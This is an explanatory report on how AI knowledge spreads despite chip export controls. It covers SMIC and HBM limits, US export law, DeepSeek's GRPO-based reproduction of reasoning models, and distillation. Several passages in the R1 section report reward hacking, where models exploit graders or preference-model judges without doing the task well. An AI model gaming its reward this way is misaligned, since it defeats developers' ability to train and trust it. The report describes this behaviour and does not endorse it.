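# How knowledge from frontier AI models reaches developers without advanced chip fabrication

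## Why chips are controlled while knowledge mostly is not

The United States and several of its allies restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. They do far less to restrict knowledge of how to build AI models. Researchers publish methods, companies sell access to their models' answers, some developers give finished models away, and most of the tests used to measure progress are public. Between 2024 and late 2026, developers in China and elsewhere drew on all of this, and some of them built models that trailed the American ones by months. How much chip controls still matter depends on how far this knowledge can substitute for chips.

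### What goes into a frontier model

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes, according to Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). She divides the inputs to a model into hardware, data and algorithms.

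Hardware supplies computing power, or compute, which people in the field count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). By a common approximation, the main training run needs 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses on each token (a piece of text a little shorter than a word) and D is the number of tokens. A model that uses 100 billion weights at a time and trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice, so 2,000 of them would need just under three months. Reading a paper can shorten that time only if the paper describes a method that needs fewer operations.

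The data include trillions of words from the web, examples that people have written with care, rankings of one answer against another, and text from other AI models. The algorithms include the model's design, the training recipe, and much practical know-how. Toner points out that an algorithmic secret may fit into a few sentences, and that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads from one company to another. Engineering skill overlaps with this know-how but is hard to learn from papers. Engineers have to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks and notice when a training run is going wrong.

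Training happens in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across a huge body of general text, and after each batch the software adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text fluently but is a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a useful one. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers and the model learns to predict them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires training environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic checking, such as maths problems with known answers or broken programs with tests that pass once the program is repaired. Since 2024, developers have relied on reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models,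 which write out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer.

A developer can borrow more from another model at some of these stages than at others. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer can use the other model's answers directly as examples. Those answers are a much poorer substitute for the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, and reinforcement learning depends on attempts by the model being trained.

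AI companies use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Researchers need these experiments to check whether an idea that works in a small model still works in a big one. According to the same essay, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. This ratio is called a compute gap. A capability gap is the difference in measured performance between the two groups' models, and it can be much smaller than the compute gap would suggest.

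### Who lacks advanced fabrication

Very few companies make leading-edge chips. Nvidia, Google and Apple design their own but have them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced designs, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the only other serious contenders. OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral, the British government and universities don't own such plants. They can buy chips or rent time on them, and their main obstacle is money. Chinese developers also lack leading-edge fabrication at home, but they face a legal barrier to buying chips abroad as well.

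China's largest foundry, SMIC, is several years behind TSMC. Much of the gap comes from lithography, the step that prints a circuit's pattern onto silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it, and the Dutch government has not let ASML ship one to China. So SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines and has to print a fine layer in several passes, each of which adds cost and another chance of misalignment.

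In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, to see how far SMIC has got by this method. Its N+3 process, the most advanced in China, packs in transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, a 7-nanometre-class process that is several generations old. (Names like "7-nanometre" label generations and no longer measure anything on the chip.) The tightest wiring on the SMIC chip repeats every 32.5 nanometres, against 36 on Intel's newest process, but Ahmad and Wagner call that figure cherry-picked. The chip's weak point is efficiency. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5, a more than fivefold difference in work per watt, though some of that difference comes from Huawei's core design rather than SMIC's manufacturing. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, an analysis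 of the same processor by the rival laboratory TechInsights, also places the process well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre generation.

Huawei has since tried to increase density by stacking instead of shrinking. Its Kirin 9050 Pro stacks layers of logic, a technique the company calls LogicFolding. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi, 2026) describes the results as impressive.

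Phone chips are an imperfect guide to AI chips, however. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimetres, and AI processors are often several times larger, so each one is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the share of chips without defects is e^(−A×d), where A is the chip's area and d is the number of defects per unit of area. At an illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 76% of chips the size of the Kirin would have no defects, compared with 30% of chips measuring 6 square centimetres. Manufacturers can recover some defective chips by switching off the faulty parts. Even so, a process good enough for phones may yield few usable AI processors per wafer.

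Quantity is probably the tighter limit in late 2026. Fifteen Chinese chip companies are competing for SMIC's 7-nanometre-class lines, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. The Straits Times (2026), in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, reports that Huawei, whose Ascend line is the main domestic alternative to Nvidia, cannot meet demand and recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%. According to the same report, DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese developers, plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, but it and its peers still train largely on Nvidia hardware.

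Memory is the other bottleneck. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of vertically stacked memory chips and moves data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron supply nearly all of it. China's CXMT decided to start limited production of an advanced type, HBM3E, even though only 20% to 30% of its output works, against around 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). At those rates, CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many units as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones. One of Reuters' sources said the working parts perform more like the previous generation. Huawei says its Ascend 950 uses memory of its own design but has not said who makes it, and as of late November no Chinese manufacturer was producing HBM in volume, according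 to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026).

Chinese state media are more optimistic, and some of their evidence is solid. Huawei now expects its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) in the newspaper Global Times. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8% of it from China. Industry observers quoted in the same newspaper's *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) call the move to domestic chips irreversible. But the revenue figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because SMIC's co-chief executive credited the unexpected growth to parts such as controllers and specialty memory, which AI servers need in large numbers but which do none of the intensive computation.

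### Four years of chip controls

The case for controlling chips rests on the fact that they are physical objects. Officials can count them, and each chip can be in only one place at a time. A serious training run takes thousands of chips, which makes them harder to hide. Their supply chain is also very narrow, so a few governments acting together can restrict most of the world's output. As Toner notes, stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to a leading-edge plant.

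In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its first broad rule to keep China from obtaining the compute for advanced military and AI systems. The rule required a licence for any chip that reached two thresholds. The first was a speed score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992 on the first and exactly 600 on the second, so the rule covered it. BIS restricted chipmaking tools at the same time, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands placed limits on their own toolmakers.

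Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed but had slower links between chips. Chinese companies could buy these legally until October 2023, when BIS stopped using link speed as a criterion for its controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less arithmetic speed but plenty of fast memory, making it better suited to operating models than training them. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory itself. The H20 stayed on sale until April 2025, when the Trump administration stopped it, but the administration reversed that decision in the summer. In January 2026 BIS allowed case-by-case licences for the H200, a considerably stronger chip than the H20, though Chinese companies still could not buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips directly.

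In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that also covered the weights of certain models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and BIS formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, in a rule that also covers Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad. In a client briefing, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster acknowledges that controls have not tightened steadily but sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter control.

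That last extension points to a weakness in the argument that chips are easy to control because they are physical objects. Smugglers bring Blackwell chips into China, in what The Straits Times calls modest quantities, but a company can also rent chips in another country. Renting turns a good that officials can count into a service delivered over a network, and to control that service they have to know who the customer is. Chips are still easier to control than ideas, but the difference is smaller than it was in 2022.

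### How US law treats knowledge

American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, apply to "technology", defined as the information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Emailing the manufacturing details of an advanced AI chip to Shanghai requires a licence, just as shipping the chip does.

Under the US deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. A conversation or a look at a screen can count as a release. The rule doesn't apply to green card holders or people granted asylum, so it mainly affects employees and students on temporary visas. For example, a chip company that hires a Chinese engineer on a work visa may need a licence before she can see certain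 design files.

These controls stop applying to information once its owner has published it. Publishing means making it available without restrictions on passing it further, for example in a journal or a library, at an open conference, or on a website that anyone can visit. This exclusion has narrow exceptions, including for some encryption software, but it doesn't depend on how useful the information is or who reads it. A separate exclusion covers technology that arises in fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish.

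Fundamental research is mostly uncontrolled because of a policy debate during the Cold War. In the early 1980s, some Reagan administration officials wanted controls on conferences and papers because they worried that Soviet scientists were acquiring technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson reported in 1982 that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology, but that very little of it came from open science. The panel also thought that secrecy would slow American research more than it hindered the Soviet Union. President Reagan largely accepted these conclusions in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), signed in September 1985. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify work when national security requires control. The directive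 defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, in contrast to proprietary research and industrial development.

Much of the most consequential frontier AI research is proprietary work done inside companies, so NSDD-189 doesn't protect it. But the list of controlled technologies has no general entry for methods of training a language model. A company can usually share these methods abroad without a licence, unless the recipient is on a government blacklist or the purpose is forbidden, such as weapons work. If the company publishes them, the regulations no longer apply. In practice, the company decides what to publish by weighing its reputation and ability to recruit against the help it gives competitors, and it isn't required to consider anything else.

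Changing the law would be easier to justify for corporate secrets than it was for physics seminars, but it would still face problems. A licence requirement for publishing would conflict with the First Amendment, which makes it very hard for the government to block speech in advance. American companies also read what others publish. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's methods as real innovation from a developer with little compute, and notes that richer laboratories can copy poorer ones too. Finally, inspectors can't recover a leaked method the way they can seize a smuggled chip.

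### Four routes, and what each can carry

Competitors can gain knowledge by hiring a company's researchers, and people can steal its files. In January 2026, for example, former Google engineer Linwei Ding was convicted of taking confidential material, much of it on AI chips. These two routes have their own remedies. Most of the knowledge discussed below spread by four other routes.

Publications and demonstrations spread ideas, but sometimes they reveal only that an idea works. Even that helps competitors decide where to spend their effort. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile and gives an example from biology. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, although little about it was public. Papers tend to leave out what failed. A team following a paper must still run experiments to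 find the settings that work with its own data and hardware, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

Anyone with an account can send questions to a model through its API, the paid interface for software, and use the answers as worked examples to train another model. This is called distillation, and it suits post-training best. It transfers skills that the new model's developer thought to ask about, in the form of text, but not the original model's weights. Toner describes it as a way to accelerate or skip certain phases of development and stresses that it cannot copy a model wholesale. Export law barely covers ordinary chatbot answers. The main barrier is contractual, as the leading American companies forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models.

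Open weights are the only route that delivers the whole result of a large training run. A developer who downloads an open-weight model can run it, alter it and build on it without paying for the compute used to train it. The download doesn't include the training data or, often, the full training recipe, so it isn't enough on its own to produce the next model. Running the model for many users also takes chips. The weights are fixed on release, so the developer depends on later releases or their own compute for newer models.

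Public benchmarks are the least obvious of the four. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a way to score the results, and it contains no method for solving them. But it defines success, which is hard to do for tasks like software repair, and it lets a small team find out within hours whether a change helped. Where scoring is automatic, developers can also use the same design, with new tasks, as a training environment for reinforcement learning. They still need access to chips to run the attempts, which often number in the millions.

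## How DeepSeek reproduced OpenAI's reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 in competition mathematics and came close in many other tests. OpenAI had published neither its method nor the model's weights. DeepSeek did have OpenAI's demonstration that a reasoning model could be built, a strong base model, and published research, including some of its own.

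### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) mainly showed competitors that reinforcement learning on reasoning works at scale. According to the announcement, this training taught o1 to notice its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that wasn't working. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

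OpenAI also published two plots of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the compute used for training and one against the compute used for thinking before an answer. Accuracy rose steadily in both, but the compute axis was logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying the compute. Competitors could see that adding either kind of compute still improved accuracy. They could also read a few complete reasoning traces that OpenAI had chosen as samples.

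OpenAI didn't disclose the algorithm, the training problems, how it scored attempts, the model's size or the amount of compute. It also hid o1's raw reasoning traces from customers, showing them only a model-written summary. Its reasons included "competitive advantage" and a wish to monitor reasoning that hadn't been trained to look acceptable. A rival could have used each raw trace as a worked example for its own model.

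That left several plausible explanations of how o1 worked. OpenAI might have trained a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, or it might have used tree search, as Go programs do. DeepSeek tried both ideas but couldn't get either to work well enough at scale.

### From V3 to R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that worked. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained version of a model it had released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion of them on each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, estimated as 6 × weights used per token × training tokens.

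The team then trained R1-Zero to test whether a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without supervised fine-tuning on example solutions. A short instruction told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second, each between a separate pair of markers. A program set the reward by simple rules, comparing mathematical answers with the known solution and running code against test cases. The model earned a further reward for using the markers correctly. The team avoided using another model to judge the reasoning because, in long training runs, a model tends to find answers that score well with such a judge without being good.

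The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Its answers also grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had given the model traces containing them to imitate. But the base model's pretraining data had included a lot of step-by-step mathematics and code, and the team believes this gave reinforcement learning plausible attempts to select from.

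### How GRPO scores an attempt

The algorithm behind R1-Zero is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek had published it in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. For each question the model writes a group of G attempts, and the software gives each attempt i a reward rᵢ. It then calculates the attempt's advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group:

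Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. The software adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one attempt in 16 were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so a correct attempt affects the weights more when the question is hard and few attempts succeed.

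The full objective limits how far the model can move in one update. For each attempt, the software tries to maximise

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

and averages the result over the group. Here ρᵢ is the probability of the attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The clip function removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set range. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

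GRPO simplifies PPO, an algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO normally needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished answer. The second model takes up memory and compute, and the prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, where later steps may reverse earlier ones. GRPO instead uses the average reward for a group of answers to the same question.

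If all 16 attempts at a question fail, they receive the same reward, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. The base model therefore has to succeed occasionally before training can improve it. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights did not improve meaningfully on AIME, as they began to repeat themselves when their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion weights did improve. Anyone could copy the algorithm, but it was much less useful to developers without a capable base model.

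### Cold-start data and later training

R1-Zero reasoned well, but it mixed English and Chinese, and its reasoning traces were hard to read. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four rounds.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples known as cold-start data. The team had R1-Zero attempt thousands of problems and kept the traces that were readable and ended in correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The team then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO and an additional reward for staying in one language.

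In the third round, the team used the improved model to produce about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on the whole set. The last round was more reinforcement learning, with some rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. These rewards came from models trained to predict human preferences, because no simple rule can check such qualities. The team used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, since longer use led to reward hacking.

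| Model | Last training round | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IFEval) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on cold-start data | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
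| R1 | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

After all four rounds, R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME but was a much better assistant. The extra training also hurt performance on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5% and R1-Zero 75.8%. DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train several smaller models.

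### Scores, chips and cost

By January 2025 OpenAI had a newer version of o1, which scored 79.2% on AIME 2024, just below R1. On AIME 2025, which appeared after R1's training, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. OpenAI's model was further ahead on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where it scored 47.0% and R1 scored 30.1%. Factual knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, so copying a reasoning method does little to close that gap.

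DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, the version made for China after the 2022 export controls. R1-Zero took about 198 hours and R1 about 80. Including the production of training data, the total came to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

The $294,000 covers only the reasoning training. The base model cost another $5.576 million, about 19 times as much. Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the $5.576 million leaves out earlier research and test runs. The $294,000 also excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-weight model on older A100 chips, and neither figure covers salaries. Taboga adds that DeepSeek itself supplied most of the evidence for its low costs and that later analyses raised doubts about that evidence.

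Measuring compute instead of money avoids some of these problems but adds others. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, most of them for V3's pretraining. Its speculative guess for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for the reasoning stage. The tenfold difference is therefore mainly between the two base models. It doesn't measure the compute OpenAI used to find out how to train a reasoning model, which is the part a follower has the best chance of avoiding.

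### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's outputs?

In January 2025 the press reported that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek had to respond during peer review of its paper, which *Nature* published that September. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

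DeepSeek conceded some indirect influence from OpenAI's models. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the team writes that it pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models. The team says it did not deliberately add such material in the final phase of pretraining. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* repeats this statement, so it isn't independent confirmation.

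DeepSeek also applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The model can't have learned from o1's traces, so the method doesn't depend on them. But its score was far below R1's 79.8%, and it could still have learned from text produced by older OpenAI models.

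Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told *Scientific American* that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's examples to train R1. But he thought replications by other laboratories showed that the training method was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found DeepSeek's rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it.

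R1's reasoning can therefore be explained without assuming that DeepSeek copied o1's traces, which would have been difficult because OpenAI kept the raw traces hidden. DeepSeek's denial is harder to check for the rest of its training data. Guo and colleagues promise to release the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, but their paper has "xxx" in place of the address. Anthropic later made separate accusations against DeepSeek over Anthropic's model, Claude.

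### Why knowing that something works shortens the search

A research team that doesn't know whether its goal is achievable learns very little from an early failure. If a laboratory gives a new idea a 20% chance of working, and each experiment has only a 30% chance of showing that a sound idea works, then after four failed experiments the laboratory should lower its estimate to about 6%, and it would probably move on. If a competitor has already shown that the idea works, the same four failures mean only that the laboratory hasn't found the right setup. DeepSeek's failures with its smaller models were of this second kind, and a team that had seen o1's results had good reason to try again with a larger model.

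The near-reproduction of AlphaFold 2 followed a similar course. By late 2020 Google DeepMind had demonstrated the system but disclosed only the outline of its design. An academic team built its own version, RoseTTAFold, from that outline, and the two groups published their papers on the same day in July 2021. Epoch AI read the scores off a chart and found that RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% on a measure of structural similarity, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. It estimated that training took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations for RoseTTAFold and 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2. The academics built a good system from the outline, but the missing details and the smaller training run together lowered its score by about ten percentage points.

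It is less clear how much DeepSeek owed to o1. DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning for mathematics in early 2024, and its ambiguous account of the Qwen2-Math experiment could mean that the team ran it before OpenAI announced o1. If so, o1 may have changed how much DeepSeek was willing to spend on an approach it was already testing. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic built a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement, which would be plausible for a company that already had the chips, the base model and most of the ideas.

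OpenAI's lead was probably longer than the four months between the releases of o1 and R1, since OpenAI must have had a working model for some time before September 2024.

### What papers leave out

The R1 paper is unusually open about two methods that failed. When the team tried grading each reasoning step, they found it hard to define a step, to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, and to stop the model from exploiting the grader. Tree search failed because text has far more possible continuations than chess, and because it was difficult to train a model to judge unfinished answers. Knowing this can save a good deal of compute for developers who might otherwise have spent months on either method.

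Even so, DeepSeek left out a lot. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, points out that DeepSeek doesn't say when it made these failed attempts relative to R1-Zero. They may have led the team to its simpler method or been side projects. The January 2025 version of the paper also said very little about the cold-start data. Three months later, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, still described the exact make-up of that data as unknown. The later version of the paper explains how the team produced the data.

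Small settings can matter as much as the main idea. When DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse with one setting at 0.95, the default in most public software. With it set to 1.0, PPO nearly caught up. Someone who tried only the default could easily have blamed the algorithm. DeepSeek also had to write software that moved several large models in and out of the chips' memory and ran the slow checks on computer code while other work continued. A paper can describe such a system in a page, but another team still has to build and debug it.

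### Had chip controls failed?

Nvidia's share price fell 17% between 24 and 27 January 2025. According to Taboga, investors reacted mainly to the claim that DeepSeek had trained and could run a leading model very cheaply, which suggested that the industry would need fewer chips than they had assumed. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

Some people who tracked export controls thought R1 proved that the controls had failed, because a Chinese company had caught up despite them. Others thought the controls had not yet taken effect, because DeepSeek had trained R1 on chips that Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023.

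The second group was right about the chips. The H800 had few limitations besides slower link speed, so R1 shows that the 2022 rule was badly designed. But R1 is weak evidence about the stricter rule of October 2023, because chips last for years and a company that stocked up before the deadline could keep training on them well into 2025.

"Not yet" also implied that the 2023 rule would hold Chinese developers back later, and so far that prediction has been only partly right. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers had not changed much. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third on a composite index of model performance. The rule did not push Chinese models far behind within two or three years, but smuggling, foreign data centres and later licences for Nvidia chips make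 it hard to say what a consistently enforced rule would have done.

The shortage more clearly limits how many people a developer can serve. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers temporarily because demand for Kimi K3 exceeded the company's capacity. Taboga also finds that demand for AI chips did not decline in the eighteen months after R1, contrary to what investors had inferred.

R1 was also an unusually favourable case for a developer with few chips, because reasoning training was new and the first large gains took little compute. DeepSeek used 512 chips for less than two weeks to raise V3-Base's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, and export controls can't realistically prevent a run of that size. OpenAI's logarithmic plots suggest that later gains require far more compute. In software engineering, checking each attempt already took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning,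 and R1 improved only modestly on V3. The case is good evidence that controls can't stop a new method from spreading, but weak evidence about who gains most once everyone has it.

### Knowledge flowing back

American laboratories could learn more from DeepSeek's paper than DeepSeek could from OpenAI's announcement. The paper gives the algorithm, the main settings, the number of training problems of each type and the chip-hours used. DeepSeek also released the weights of both R1 and R1-Zero and let users read R1's full reasoning traces. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times. Sun told Scientific American that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

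OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish so little about their training that it is hard to know how much they used. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3's size, data and training compute in some detail. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld all three, along with the hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the index's questions also changed. The leading American companies still publish test results, safety assessments and some research, but rarely the size of their best models or how they trained them.

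This secrecy probably slows competitors down, but they may need little information to catch up. OpenAI withheld almost every technical detail of o1, and DeepSeek still had a comparable model four months later. OpenAI could not have sold o1 without revealing that its method worked. Selling access also gives competitors as many of the model's answers as they can buy, which an announcement alone can't.

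## Small models trained on a stronger model's answers

Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. This method is called distillation, with R1 as the "teacher" and the smaller models as the "students". DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the students. The smallest has 1.5 billion weights and can run on a laptop, yet it solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. Several teams have since published similar experiments, so there is fairly good evidence on how much a student gains from its teacher and how much the student must already be able to do.

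### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked at Google and wanted to turn large, slow models into small ones that the company could afford to run for many users. They noticed that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers contain useful information. Given a picture of a BMW, an image classifier assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The small model can learn something about how the large one generalises from the ratio between the two, which an ordinary label ("BMW") doesn't include.

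In a language model, the options are the tokens that could come next. The model calculates a score zᵢ for each token and turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature, T, is normally 1. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens scores of 5, 2 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%, so the student learns almost entirely from the top token. At T = 5 the probabilities are 52%, 29% and 19%, so the student also learns how the teacher ranks the alternatives.

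Training then minimises a loss that combines the teacher's probabilities with the correct answer:

L = w × T² × (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − w) × (−log q_correct)

Here p stands for the teacher's probabilities, q for the student's, and w for the weight on imitation. The sum over i uses the raised temperature and is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The term with q_correct is ordinary training on the right answer, at temperature 1. Raising the temperature to T weakens the imitation term's effect on the student's weights by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies that term by T² to compensate.

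"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (Hinton et al., 2015) describes experiments in which a small model learned from the probabilities a larger model assigned to each possible answer. On 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made only 74. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its tendency to rule out 3s, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities had shown which other digits looked a bit like a 3. In speech recognition, a single model trained this way kept more than 80% of the improvement in accuracy that Google had gained by averaging ten models.

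This form of distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for every possible token at every position, and modern vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens. Anyone with the teacher's weights can calculate these probabilities, but an API customer gets only text and, at most, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert adds that the student must split text into the same tokens as the teacher, which is partly why the method works well within a single developer's family of models.

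### Learning from text alone

In everyday use, "distillation" now usually means something simpler: supervised fine-tuning on a strong model's answers. For a question x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The student learns to give a higher probability to each token the teacher wrote. This requires only text, so it works with any teacher and any student.

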